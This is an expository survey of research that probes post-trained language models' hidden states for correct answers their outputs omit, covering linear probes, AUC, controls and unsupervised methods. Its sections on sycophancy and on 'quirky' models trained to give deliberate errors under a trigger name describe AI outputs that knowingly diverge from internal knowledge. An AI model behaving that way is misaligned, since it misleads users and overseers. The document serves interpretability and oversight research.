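# Probing aligned language models for knowledge their outputs no longer give

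## What it means for an aligned model to know an answer it does not give

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, then train further to follow instructions and avoid doing harm. The further training changes the model's answers, sometimes for the worse. The model may answer wrongly, decline to answer, or agree with a mistaken user on a question that it answered correctly before that training or still answers correctly when the question is worded differently. In some of these cases, researchers have read the correct answer from the network's internal activations, and they say that the model knows something its outputs do not give. What this claim means and how to test it depend on how these networks arrive at an answer.

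### From a prompt to an answer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer converts each token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, for example, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state.

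Each layer adds to the hidden state twice. An attention block brings in information from earlier token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network, then transforms the result at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the two steps of layer l as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

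hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ₋₁ is the hidden state that enters the layer and hₗ the one that leaves it. Applying the two equations from the bottom of the stack upwards gives

hₗ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attnₗ + MLPₗ),

where h₀ is the initial vector for the token. The hidden state is thus a running sum of everything the layers have contributed so far, and the usual name for this sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, drew a consequence that much of the later work relies on: information stays in the stream once a layer has added it, unless a later layer cancels it. They also saw hints that some components do cancel, by adding the negative of what they take in.

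The last step turns a hidden state into a prediction. Attention looks only backwards, so the final token position is the only one with access to the whole prompt, and the model predicts the next token from the hidden state there. An output matrix, the unembedding matrix, has one column u(w) for every token w in the vocabulary. As *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) sets out, the product of the last hidden state hₙ with that column is the token's raw score, or logit:

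logit(w) = hₙ · u(w)

A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The model's software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token.

Since hₙ is a sum and the unembedding is linear, every logit is a sum of contributions from individual components. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use this decomposition in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* to find which components favour which token. The difference between the logits of two candidate answers a and b, called the output margin, depends on hₙ only through its product with u(a) − u(b), so anything else in the final hidden state leaves the margin unchanged. Elhage and colleagues found that the unembedding interacts mostly with a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves room for information that has little direct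 effect on the next token. A middle layer can therefore carry an answer that does not show in the logits, and the later layers determine whether that answer ever affects them.

### From a base model to a post-trained model

Developers train a base model on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters so that the actual next token becomes more probable given the text before it. Post-training follows, usually in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict tokens, but from a chosen set of instructions and good responses. Preference optimization uses judgments of which of two responses is better. In the version that *Value Drifts* (2025) describes, developers train a separate reward model to predict those judgments, then adjust the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself. Direct preference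 optimization, which *WildTrace* (2026) lists among the standard methods, uses triplets of a question, a preferred response and a rejected one. Reinforcement learning may follow, in which the model generates several responses to a question and training favours those that score above the rest of the group. The resulting post-trained model is also called an aligned, instruct or chat model.

These methods all score text rather than the contents of hidden states, so training can succeed by changing which answer the model gives while leaving the stored fact in place. Nothing in the objective protects that fact, however. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, distinguish training that makes new behaviour reachable from training that shifts probability among behaviours the model could already reach. They also stress that a small change in one token can redirect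 everything after it, because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next. If training makes "You're right" a likely opening when a user states an opinion, the tokens that follow are conditioned on that agreement, even if the model would have written something different without it.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, remark that training on users' ratings makes models better at telling users what they want to hear. So when a post-trained model abandons a correct answer, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated view even though it is wrong) is a plausible explanation. The sycophancy need not come from post-training, though, since a base model has also learned from text in which people defer to one another.

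### Three explanations of a missing answer

Suppose a base model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra". After post-training, a user writes "I'm sure it's Sydney, but what is the capital of Australia?" and the model answers "Sydney". There are three broad explanations. Post-training may have erased the fact. The fact may be present in the hidden states without affecting the output. Or it may raise the output score for Canberra, but not enough to exceed the score for Sydney.

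An example with made-up logits shows how the three differ. In it, each city is a single token, and the user's remark adds 5 to the logit for Sydney.

| Situation | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Canberra readable from middle layers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, fact intact | 14 | 11 | 9 | yes |
| User asserts Sydney; Canberra reaches the output and loses | 14 | 16 | 9 | yes |
| User asserts Sydney; Canberra present but does not reach the output | 9 | 16 | 9 | yes |
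| User asserts Sydney; fact erased | 9 | 16 | 9 | no |

The top answer is Sydney in all three cases of pressure, but the logits differ. Where Canberra has lost the competition, its logit is still far above Melbourne's. Its probability among these three tokens is about 12%, so sampling from them would produce it roughly once in eight attempts, and anyone with access to the probabilities could find it without examining the hidden states. Where Canberra never reaches the output, it is no more likely than the wrong cities other than Sydney, and only the hidden states distinguish this case from erasure.

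Asking the question plainly can also rule out erasure. If the same post-trained model answers Canberra when nobody mentions Sydney, its parameters still hold the fact. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) used this check on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small post-trained model, keeping only questions on which the model put a probability above 0.8 on the correct choice when asked plainly. This left 400 multiple-choice questions in the humanities. When a user then forcefully asserted a wrong choice, the model switched to it on 44% of them, and forgetting cannot explain those switches. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version does not rule out erasure, because the parameters differ, so all three explanations remain possible.

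Real cases are less clear-cut than the table. Training can weaken a fact without removing it, and a particular prompt can fail to bring a fact stored in the parameters into the hidden states. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured how common failures of access are, using outputs alone. It tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given either the source text preceding it or a question with that same text as context. It counted a fact as known only if the model answered four questions about it, in two phrasings and in both directions (from subject to object and back). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them without intermediate reasoning. With reasoning, models recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but could not give directly.

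Some of the gap arises because the knowledge test is harder, requiring four successes where the encoding test requires one. The hundred words of surrounding text may also help a model guess, although the researchers filtered out completions that looked guessable. Even so, the result makes it unsafe to infer from a wrong answer that a model lacks the fact. The study did not compare base models with their post-trained versions, so it leaves open how much of the lost access post-training causes.

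### Measuring how well a score separates right from wrong

Researchers need one measure that applies to both hidden states and outputs to compare the information in each. They usually use AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct item above a randomly chosen incorrect one.

Suppose a score gives four correct answers the values 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four incorrect answers the values 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. There are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The AUC is the fraction of these pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, with a tie counting as half a pair. The correct answers at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all four incorrect ones, the one at 0.6 scores higher than three, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than two. The total is 13 pairs, so the AUC is 13/16, or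 about 0.81. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all eight values would leave the AUC at 0.81, but a rule that accepts every answer above 0.55 would fall from 75% accuracy to 50%, because it would reject everything. This makes AUC suitable for comparing scores on different scales, such as a probability and the output of a classifier. An AUC well below 0.5 means that the score separates the two groups but ranks them the wrong way round.

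*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge using a measure closely related to AUC. For each question, it computes the fraction of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct answer scores strictly higher, then averages these fractions over questions. Because answers are compared only within a question, a score that runs higher on easy questions than on hard ones does not raise the measure for that reason alone.

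Some experiments also break the hidden state into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a learned dictionary that expresses the state as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a very large set. Many features are active on inputs that share a theme, so researchers can check which features changed when a user pressured the model and then reset them to their earlier values.

### Four senses of "know"

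Research on language models uses the word "know" loosely. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) compared this use with five definitions from philosophy and found that few studies meet the definition they seem to rely on. It also surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists and found that the two groups preferred different definitions. Discussing hidden answers requires distinguishing four senses of the word.

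An answer is decodable if a trained readout, usually a linear classifier called a linear probe, can recover it from the model's hidden states. Decoding an answer shows that the states contain the information, but does not show whether the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports the worry that a complex probe may infer features that the network does not use, and Barez and colleagues classify probing as correlational evidence unless it is combined with an intervention.

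An answer ranks first in the output probabilities if the model gives it a higher probability than any other answer. The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. The model may still not produce the top-ranked answer, because it generates one token at a time and the most likely first token may belong to a less likely answer.

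A model uses its information about an answer if that information affects its output. Herrmann and Levinstein list use as one of four requirements for calling an internal state belief-like, along with accuracy, coherence across related statements, and uniformity across subjects. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) also looks for a state that causally explains the model's performance, drawing on the philosophical notion of tacit knowledge. To show that a model uses the information, an experimenter has to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes.

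Finally, a model may produce the answer on request. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) defines mastery of a fact as giving the correct answer to the corresponding question. How strict this test is depends on the number of questions. A model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but complete a paraphrase with Hamburg. It would then know the fact by a one-question test but not by the four-question test of Calderon and colleagues.

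These senses do not form a sequence in which each includes the one before. In the table, the model that gives Canberra a logit of 14 and Sydney 16 uses the fact but fails to produce it. A model that guesses may produce an answer that no readout could have predicted. The widest separation so far between the senses comes from Gekhman and colleagues, who sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three post-trained models. On 9% of the questions, a linear probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model had never generated it. This is strong evidence that an answer can be decodable without being produced, but the ranking does not show whether the models used what the probe found.

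A claim of hidden knowledge therefore has to pass several tests in order. The first is to train a linear probe, with controls that show whether it reads the answer or something correlated with it. The probe must then rank candidate answers better than the model's own output probabilities do; otherwise it has found nothing hidden. Lenses, which translate intermediate hidden states into tokens, and patching, which copies hidden states from one run into another, locate the layer where the model stops favoring the answer. Runs under user pressure test whether late layers replace it. Only a comparison with the base model can show whether post-training is the cause. In models that developers have deliberately trained to refuse or falsify answers, the experimenter knows what to look for. Steering, which alters hidden states during a run, tests whether researchers can make the model give the answer.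 The last test is whether an ordinary user could get it.

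## Training a linear probe to read the correct answer

To train a linear probe for correctness, a researcher keeps the language model's parameters fixed and fits a score that should be higher when the answer is right. Standard software does the fitting, so most of the work is choosing examples and tests that rule out explanations other than correctness for a high score.

### Building correct and incorrect answers

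The training data should contain correct and incorrect answers to the same questions. If most of the correct answers were about geography and most of the incorrect ones about chemistry, a probe could score well by detecting the subject. If each question has one correct and one incorrect answer, both groups have the same subjects and difficulty, so the probe can separate them only by something about the answers themselves.

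One way to get such pairs is to construct them. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small models whether a given conclusion followed from the premises in 600 logic problems, which combine 30 proof structures with 20 topics. They paired each valid conclusion with an invalid one that differed by one change of meaning, such as a negation or two swapped entities. This gave 1,200 trials, half valid and half invalid, with labels known from the construction. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered yes to all 1,200, so its answers did not distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones.

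The other way is to sample the model's own answers and mark them against a reference. Sampling is closer to ordinary use, but careless marking can create a false signal. When Villuri and colleagues marked written answers by keyword overlap, the label depended partly on the form of the text, so anything in the hidden states that tracked form could predict the label. When two stronger language models did the marking, the share of answers counted as correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%, and which predictors worked also changed.

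### Scoring a candidate or predicting from the question

To score a candidate answer, the researcher runs the model on the question followed by that answer and applies the probe to a hidden state from the answer. The probe can then rank any set of candidates, including the right answer and the wrong one that the model prefers. Researchers need this comparison to claim that the wrong answer has displaced a right one the model still knows.

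A hidden state taken before the answer begins cannot distinguish between candidate answers, so a yes-or-no probe on it can predict only whether the model will answer correctly. The probe may do this by detecting how hard the question is. In the experiments of Villuri and colleagues, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted correctness better than any probe on these hidden states.

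*LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used the first output token to predict whether answers from six chat models were correct, with an accuracy of about 75%. Always predicting the more common outcome can also score well if a model is usually right or usually wrong. On TriviaQA, this baseline gives 70% accuracy for Llama 3 8B, and a classifier on hidden states reached 76%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 57% and 78%. The classifiers were random forests, which can use nonlinear patterns, so the results do not show that a linear probe would do as well.

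A probe can predict a numerical answer from a hidden state that precedes it. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, ran models on the neutral sentence "This document describes", followed by the name of a country, an occupation or another entity. From the last hidden state, they predicted the number the model gives about that entity when a special prompt overcomes its refusal, whether or not that number is true.

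### Choosing the token position and the layer

Many tokens in a free-form answer have no bearing on whether it is correct. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, therefore looked for the exact answer tokens, the ones that would change whether the answer is correct if they were altered. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford". The table gives the AUC of linear probes at three positions in two post-trained models. Winobias tests whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to, and Math consists of word problems.

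| Position of the hidden state | Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | Mistral 7B, Winobias | Mistral 7B, Math | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B, Winobias | Llama 3 8B, Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Last generated token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Probing at the exact answer position scores 2 to 18 points higher than probing at the last generated token. The way Orgad and colleagues located the answer on open-ended questions could inflate this gain. They used string matching if the answer was correct and asked a language model to find it if not. If the two methods tend to choose different kinds of token, the position itself indicates something about whether the answer is correct.

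The choice of token position may affect a probe's scores more than the conclusions drawn from them. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) compared the final token, the token just before the exact answer and the last token of the exact answer, using the outputs of both attention and MLP blocks. The trends were the same in every configuration.

Probe performance varies more between layers. In Qwen3-0.6B, Villuri and colleagues found AUCs of at most 0.60 up to layer 4, rising to about 0.95 by layer 16. Orgad and colleagues also got their best results from middle to late layers. Researchers usually fit a probe at each layer and then select one, which creates a problem for testing, discussed below.

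### Fitting the probe

Let h be a hidden state of d numbers, and let y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The probe has a weight vector w of the same length and a constant b. Logistic regression turns their combination into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Fitting chooses w and b to minimise

L(w, b) = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

over the n training examples. The sum penalises confident mistakes, and the last term penalises large weights. Without this second penalty, called L2 regularisation, the probe could fit almost anything. A linear classifier on vectors of 4,096 numbers can in general separate up to 4,097 examples perfectly under any assignment of labels, including a random one. Perfect accuracy on the training data is therefore no evidence of anything.

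When the target is a number, ridge regression replaces the logistic formula. It minimises the squared error with the same kind of penalty, and Shrivastava and Holtzman give its solution as

ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀy

where each row of A is one hidden state, y lists the target numbers and I is the identity matrix.

A simpler probe needs no optimisation. The difference-in-means probe, which Marks and Tegmark studied in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), averages the hidden states of the correct answers, μ₁, and those of the incorrect answers, μ₀, and uses the direction between them:

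w = μ₁ − μ₀

The score of a new answer is w·h. The difference-in-means and logistic regression probes can give different scores. Suppose the first coordinate of the hidden state holds the truth signal plus some noise, and the second holds only the same noise. The class means differ only in the first coordinate, so the difference-in-means probe uses that coordinate and keeps its noise. Logistic regression can subtract the second coordinate from the first to cancel the noise, which gives a better score. But if the noise in the two coordinates is unrelated on a new subject, the subtraction adds noise.

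*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) reports that Marks and Tegmark found the simple direction more robust to changes of data and better suited to interventions on the model. In their own experiments, Mallen and colleagues found that it ranked answers relatively poorly on data like the training data but did well on other data. Intervening on it also affected the model's output much more than intervening on the logistic direction. Its advantage in transfer was small, though, and the two methods performed almost equally when they moved probes to harder questions in a context where the model answered wrongly.

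### Testing on subjects the probe has not seen

Researchers usually fit the probe on a random part of the data and measure AUC on the rest, which can mislead. If a model gave one answer to each of 1,000 geography questions and 1,000 chemistry questions, and got 80% of the geography and 20% of the chemistry right, then 80% of its correct answers would be about geography, compared with 20% of its incorrect answers.

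Take a probe that detects only the subject and scores every geography answer above every chemistry answer. When it compares a random correct answer with a random incorrect one, there are three outcomes:

- The correct answer is about geography and the incorrect one about chemistry (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64). The probe ranks them properly.
- Both answers are about the same subject (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32). The scores tie, which counts as half.
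- The correct answer is about chemistry and the incorrect one about geography (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). The probe ranks them the wrong way round.

The AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, although the probe has no information about whether any particular answer is right.

Suppose the probe also carries some real information about correctness, so that within a subject it ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one 70% of the time. Its AUC on a random split becomes 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.7, or about 0.86. If the researcher fits a probe on geography alone and tests it on chemistry, the subject no longer helps, and the AUC can fall to 0.70 or lower.

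| Result | What a researcher may conclude |
|---|---|
| 0.86 on a random split | The probe can flag likely errors among further questions from the same mix of subjects |
| 0.70 on a random split, comparing only answers within a subject | The hidden states carry information about correctness beyond the subject, perhaps in a different form for each subject |
| 0.70 on a subject left out of training | One direction separates right from wrong in both subjects |
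| 0.50 on a subject left out of training | The probe found no shared direction; each subject may still have its own |

Using one answer of each kind per question would have prevented the first error. Holding out whole groups is still necessary, because the same template or line of reasoning can recur across questions. Villuri and colleagues fitted their probe on 29 of the 30 proof structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every structure. On Qwen3-0.6B, the model that always answered yes, the AUC was 0.964. Because problems with the same structure are not independent, the researchers resampled whole structures to estimate the uncertainty, which gave an interval from 0.950 to 0.976.

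Choosing the layer can also inflate the result. If 32 layers held no information about the correct answer, their measured AUCs would scatter around 0.5. With independent errors and a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of the 32 would average about 0.56. Neighbouring layers have similar errors, so the real effect is smaller, but a researcher who picks the best layer on the test data will still report too high an AUC.

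Researchers can avoid inflating a probe's score by choosing the layer using only the training structures, then testing only that layer on the structure left out. Villuri and colleagues did this and selected layer 18 in all 30 rounds. The precaution changed their result by at most 0.001. Shrivastava and Holtzman reported results from the layer that scored best on their evaluation set, so their correlations are somewhat too high.

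### Memorised answers and revealing wording

A probe can also succeed by memorising its training items. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their probes predicted properties of words, such as part of speech. In the control task, every distinct word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The labels have no meaning, so a probe can predict them only by remembering which word got which label. The measure they derived from this is

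selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

As a control task for a correctness probe, a researcher could give each distinct answer, such as "Paris", a random label, train a probe to predict these labels, and test it on new questions with the same possible answers. Suppose the probe reaches 85% accuracy on correctness and 80% on the random labels. The difference, called selectivity, is 5 points, so memorising which answers tend to be right could account for most of the score on correctness. If no answer occurs in both the training and the test data, memorising cannot help, and accuracy on the control task should fall to chance.

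A probe with high selectivity may still rely partly on wording, because wording can be a real and general cue. For instance, false statements made by inserting "not" may sound less plausible than true ones, regardless of the premises. Villuri and colleagues tested for this by fitting probes to hidden states from inputs without the premises, which made it impossible to check whether the conclusion followed. The AUC was still 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises, so much of the probes' apparent ability to read logical validity came from the conclusion alone.

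The size of this effect depended on how the false conclusions were made. When they were negated, the probe without premises reached 0.933. When they used the same words with the roles swapped, it reached only 0.592, while the probe with premises reached 0.915. The role-swap result is much better evidence that the model had computed whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

They then built a task in which the wording gave no clue to the answer. The model read a series of moves on a grid and judged whether a proposed final position was correct. Every false position was the true endpoint of another series. A probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500. With the moves included, the AUC was 0.70 for paths of two or three steps and 0.58 for paths of four to six. The low score on longer paths is reassuring about the method, because the model could not follow those paths and so had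 little knowledge for the probe to find.

### Right answers among repeated wrong ones

An earlier experiment, by Orgad and colleagues in 2024, used base and post-trained versions of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They sampled 30 answers to each question and selected the one that a probe at the exact answer token scored highest. When they asked Mistral 7B which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, it answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the correct answer, once, and the probe scored Blaenavon highest.

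The next table covers questions on which a post-trained model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time but gave the right answer at least once. The model's usual answer is the one it gives when it picks the most probable token at each step.

| Model and task | Usual answer correct | Random sample correct | Probe's choice correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 11% | 15% | 53% |
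| Mistral 7B, Math | 10% | 20% | 82% |
| Mistral 7B, Winobias | 18% | 20% | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 12% | 22% | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B, Winobias | 11% | 15% | 67% |

These large gains are for a selected group of questions and do not describe errors in general, because the probe could not choose a right answer that never appeared among the 30 samples. Over all TriviaQA questions, the probe raised the accuracy of the post-trained Mistral model from 63% to 71%, while taking the most frequent answer gave 67%. With the base version of Mistral, the probe reached 62%, no better than the 63% from the model's usual answer.

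The probe also made mistakes. On TriviaQA questions that the post-trained Mistral model mostly answered correctly, the model's most frequent answer was right 99% of the time, and the probe's choice was right 89% of the time. The probe is therefore better treated as a second, imperfect source of information than as access to what the model really believes. It also may not have needed the hidden states, because the text of the answers or their output probabilities might have worked as well.

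Orgad and colleagues next trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most AUCs were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence for a general representation of truth, because a score based only on the output logits explained most of the success and the probes rarely beat it on unfamiliar tasks. The measure was also lenient, because it counted an AUC of 0.3 as 0.7 to allow for signals that reverse between datasets, even though anyone relying on such a probe would usually choose the wrong answers.

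Probes did transfer fairly well between tasks that call for similar skills, such as from one set of factual questions to another or from one test of common sense to another. This fits the last row of the table on geography and chemistry, in which a model represents correctness in more than one way. When a probe fails on post-trained answers in a new domain, the failure may therefore reflect the probe's training data more than any knowledge the model has lost.

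### Models trained to answer wrongly

When a model makes an ordinary mistake, nobody can be sure that it had the right answer to begin with. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues removed this doubt by deliberately training models to make errors. They fine-tuned eight models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. The training rewarded correct answers when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and a systematic error when "Bob" appeared. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

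They trained probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. On Alice's prompts the correct answer and the model's output coincide, so a probe might learn either of them, and Bob's prompts show which. To measure the outcome, they calculated how much of the difference between Bob's errors and Alice's correct answers a probe recovers:

share recovered = (AUC of the probe − AUC floor) / (AUC ceiling − AUC floor)

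The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's prompts with Bob's labels, and the ceiling is the score of one trained on Alice's prompts with the true labels. The best method, a logistic regression that reads the hidden states for both possible answers, recovered 89% of the difference between the two. In a harder test, the probe was trained on Alice's easiest questions and applied to Bob's hardest ones. It recovered 75% of the difference, with an AUC of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

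Probes on middle layers usually predicted the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes predicted Bob's. Performance on Alice's prompts does not reveal this difference, so Mallen and colleagues chose a layer using a rule that needs no data from Bob. They took the earliest layer whose AUC margin above 0.5 was at least 95% of the best layer's margin. If the best layer had an AUC of 0.90, for example, they would take the first layer to reach 0.88.

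This is strong evidence that a model can output an error it was trained to make while its hidden states still encode the correct answer. The finding applies only partly to post-training, because these models still had to produce the correct answer for Alice, and even Bob's addition errors depend on the true sum. Post-training that discourages an answer in every context creates no similar need to retain it.

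### Probes trained without labels

All these probes need labels from someone who knows the right answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".

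The two texts differ in their last word as well as in their truth. To remove the first difference, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state. It then fits a linear probe that gives the two texts the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and minimises the average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to nearly one. The second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for every question. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and if both are 0.5, it is 0.25. The final score for "yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 in the first case.

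The CCS loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means true. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, so they still used the labels. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted so that both options were equally frequent, and 83.7% for a logistic regression trained with labels. When misleading examples in the prompt reduced the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, the accuracy of CCS did not fall.

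Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, objected that a probe can minimise the loss without tracking truth. It can instead track any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it mentions a colour, by giving p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has the property and the reverse when it does not. The two probabilities then always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero, its minimum. The proof shows that such a probe exists but does not show that training will find it.

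Training a probe without labels can find a feature other than the correct answer. In one experiment, researchers gave the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The accuracy of CCS and two other unsupervised methods at identifying a review's sentiment fell to chance. Many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly, and whether a probe did so depended only on its random starting values.

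A more realistic version added a fictional expert's opinion to each review, and the unsupervised probes then predicted the expert's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With an instruction-tuned model, the effect was similarly clear only when the opinion was repeated emphatically. This is a serious weakness for research on sycophancy, because a user's stated view is the same kind of feature. A researcher using a probe trained without labels might mistake what the user believes for what the model knows.

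Mallen and colleagues offer a partial defence of CCS. In their models, CCS probes rarely switched to Bob's errors, even in late layers where supervised probes did. But the CCS probes were less accurate, and recovered 54% of the difference when trained on Alice's easy questions, compared with 75% for the best supervised method. Because CCS needs no labels, it should be able to train on all the prompts, including Bob's, but when it did, it recovered only 15%.

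## Checking whether the model's output probabilities already hold the answer

A probe can outperform a model's answers without finding anything hidden from the output. Before a model says yes or no, it assigns a probability to each word, and the answer shows only which word is more likely. Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 2% after every true statement and 10% after every false one. It says yes to all of them, so its answers don't separate true from false. But checking whether the probability of "no" exceeds 5% would separate them perfectly, so even a perfect probe would add nothing.

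The probe therefore has to beat the best score that researchers can compute from the output probabilities. When Gekhman and colleagues made this comparison for recalled facts, they found that probes ranked answers much better than the output probabilities did. Villuri and colleagues tested logical conclusions instead and found that the output probabilities held most of the information the probes could extract.

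### Ranking every candidate answer

Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge with K, the fraction of correct–incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scores strictly higher. K depends on which score is used: an external score uses only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score may use its hidden states. The model has hidden knowledge if the average K of an internal score exceeds that of every external score by a statistically significant amount.

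The researchers used three external scores. The first is the probability of the whole answer given the question, which is the product of its token probabilities. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so the second score takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For the third, P(True), the researchers show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct (A) or incorrect (B), and take the probability of "A" relative to "B".

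The scores can disagree sharply. When asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a model has to recognise a bus made by Volvo Buses, although BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores to two correct and four incorrect answers:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability | Probability per token | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
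| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. Plain probability ranks "Volvo" above every incorrect answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. P(True) does better, although its tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" counts as a failure. The probe orders all eight pairs correctly, but its scores are all below 0.5, so as a yes-or-no classifier it would have rejected even the correct answers.

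The main experiment tested three post-trained models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with questions about who a person's spouse is, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which record label a musician is on. Another language model marked the 1,000 sampled answers to each question. On 64% of the questions, the reference answer was not among the samples, so the researchers added it by hand. They trained the probe on questions about other people and companies, so memorised facts don't explain its success. Telltale wording doesn't explain it either, because in a check on Qwen3-32B, classifiers that used only the words of the question and answer were right about 50% of the time on balanced data, compared with 64% for the probe.

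The probe had the highest average K for every model on every type of question. It beat the best external score by 14% for Llama, 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma, an average of 40%. These percentages are relative, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would be a gap of 40%. In a smaller trial on Qwen3-32B, with 200 samples per question, the gap was 12.5%. P(True) was always the strongest external score, and Llama's gap would have been considerably wider without it. The amount of knowledge that appears hidden therefore depends partly on how many ways researchers have tried to read the output.

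On 9% of questions in one version of the paper and 7.2% in another, the probe ranked a true answer first even though the model never gave it. The lower figure counts only questions where no sampled answer was correct, the reference answer had a probability below 0.01, and the probe ranked it above every incorrect candidate. A random ranking would put one correct answer above 100 incorrect ones about 1% of the time, so luck could plausibly explain the result only for questions with few distinct candidates.

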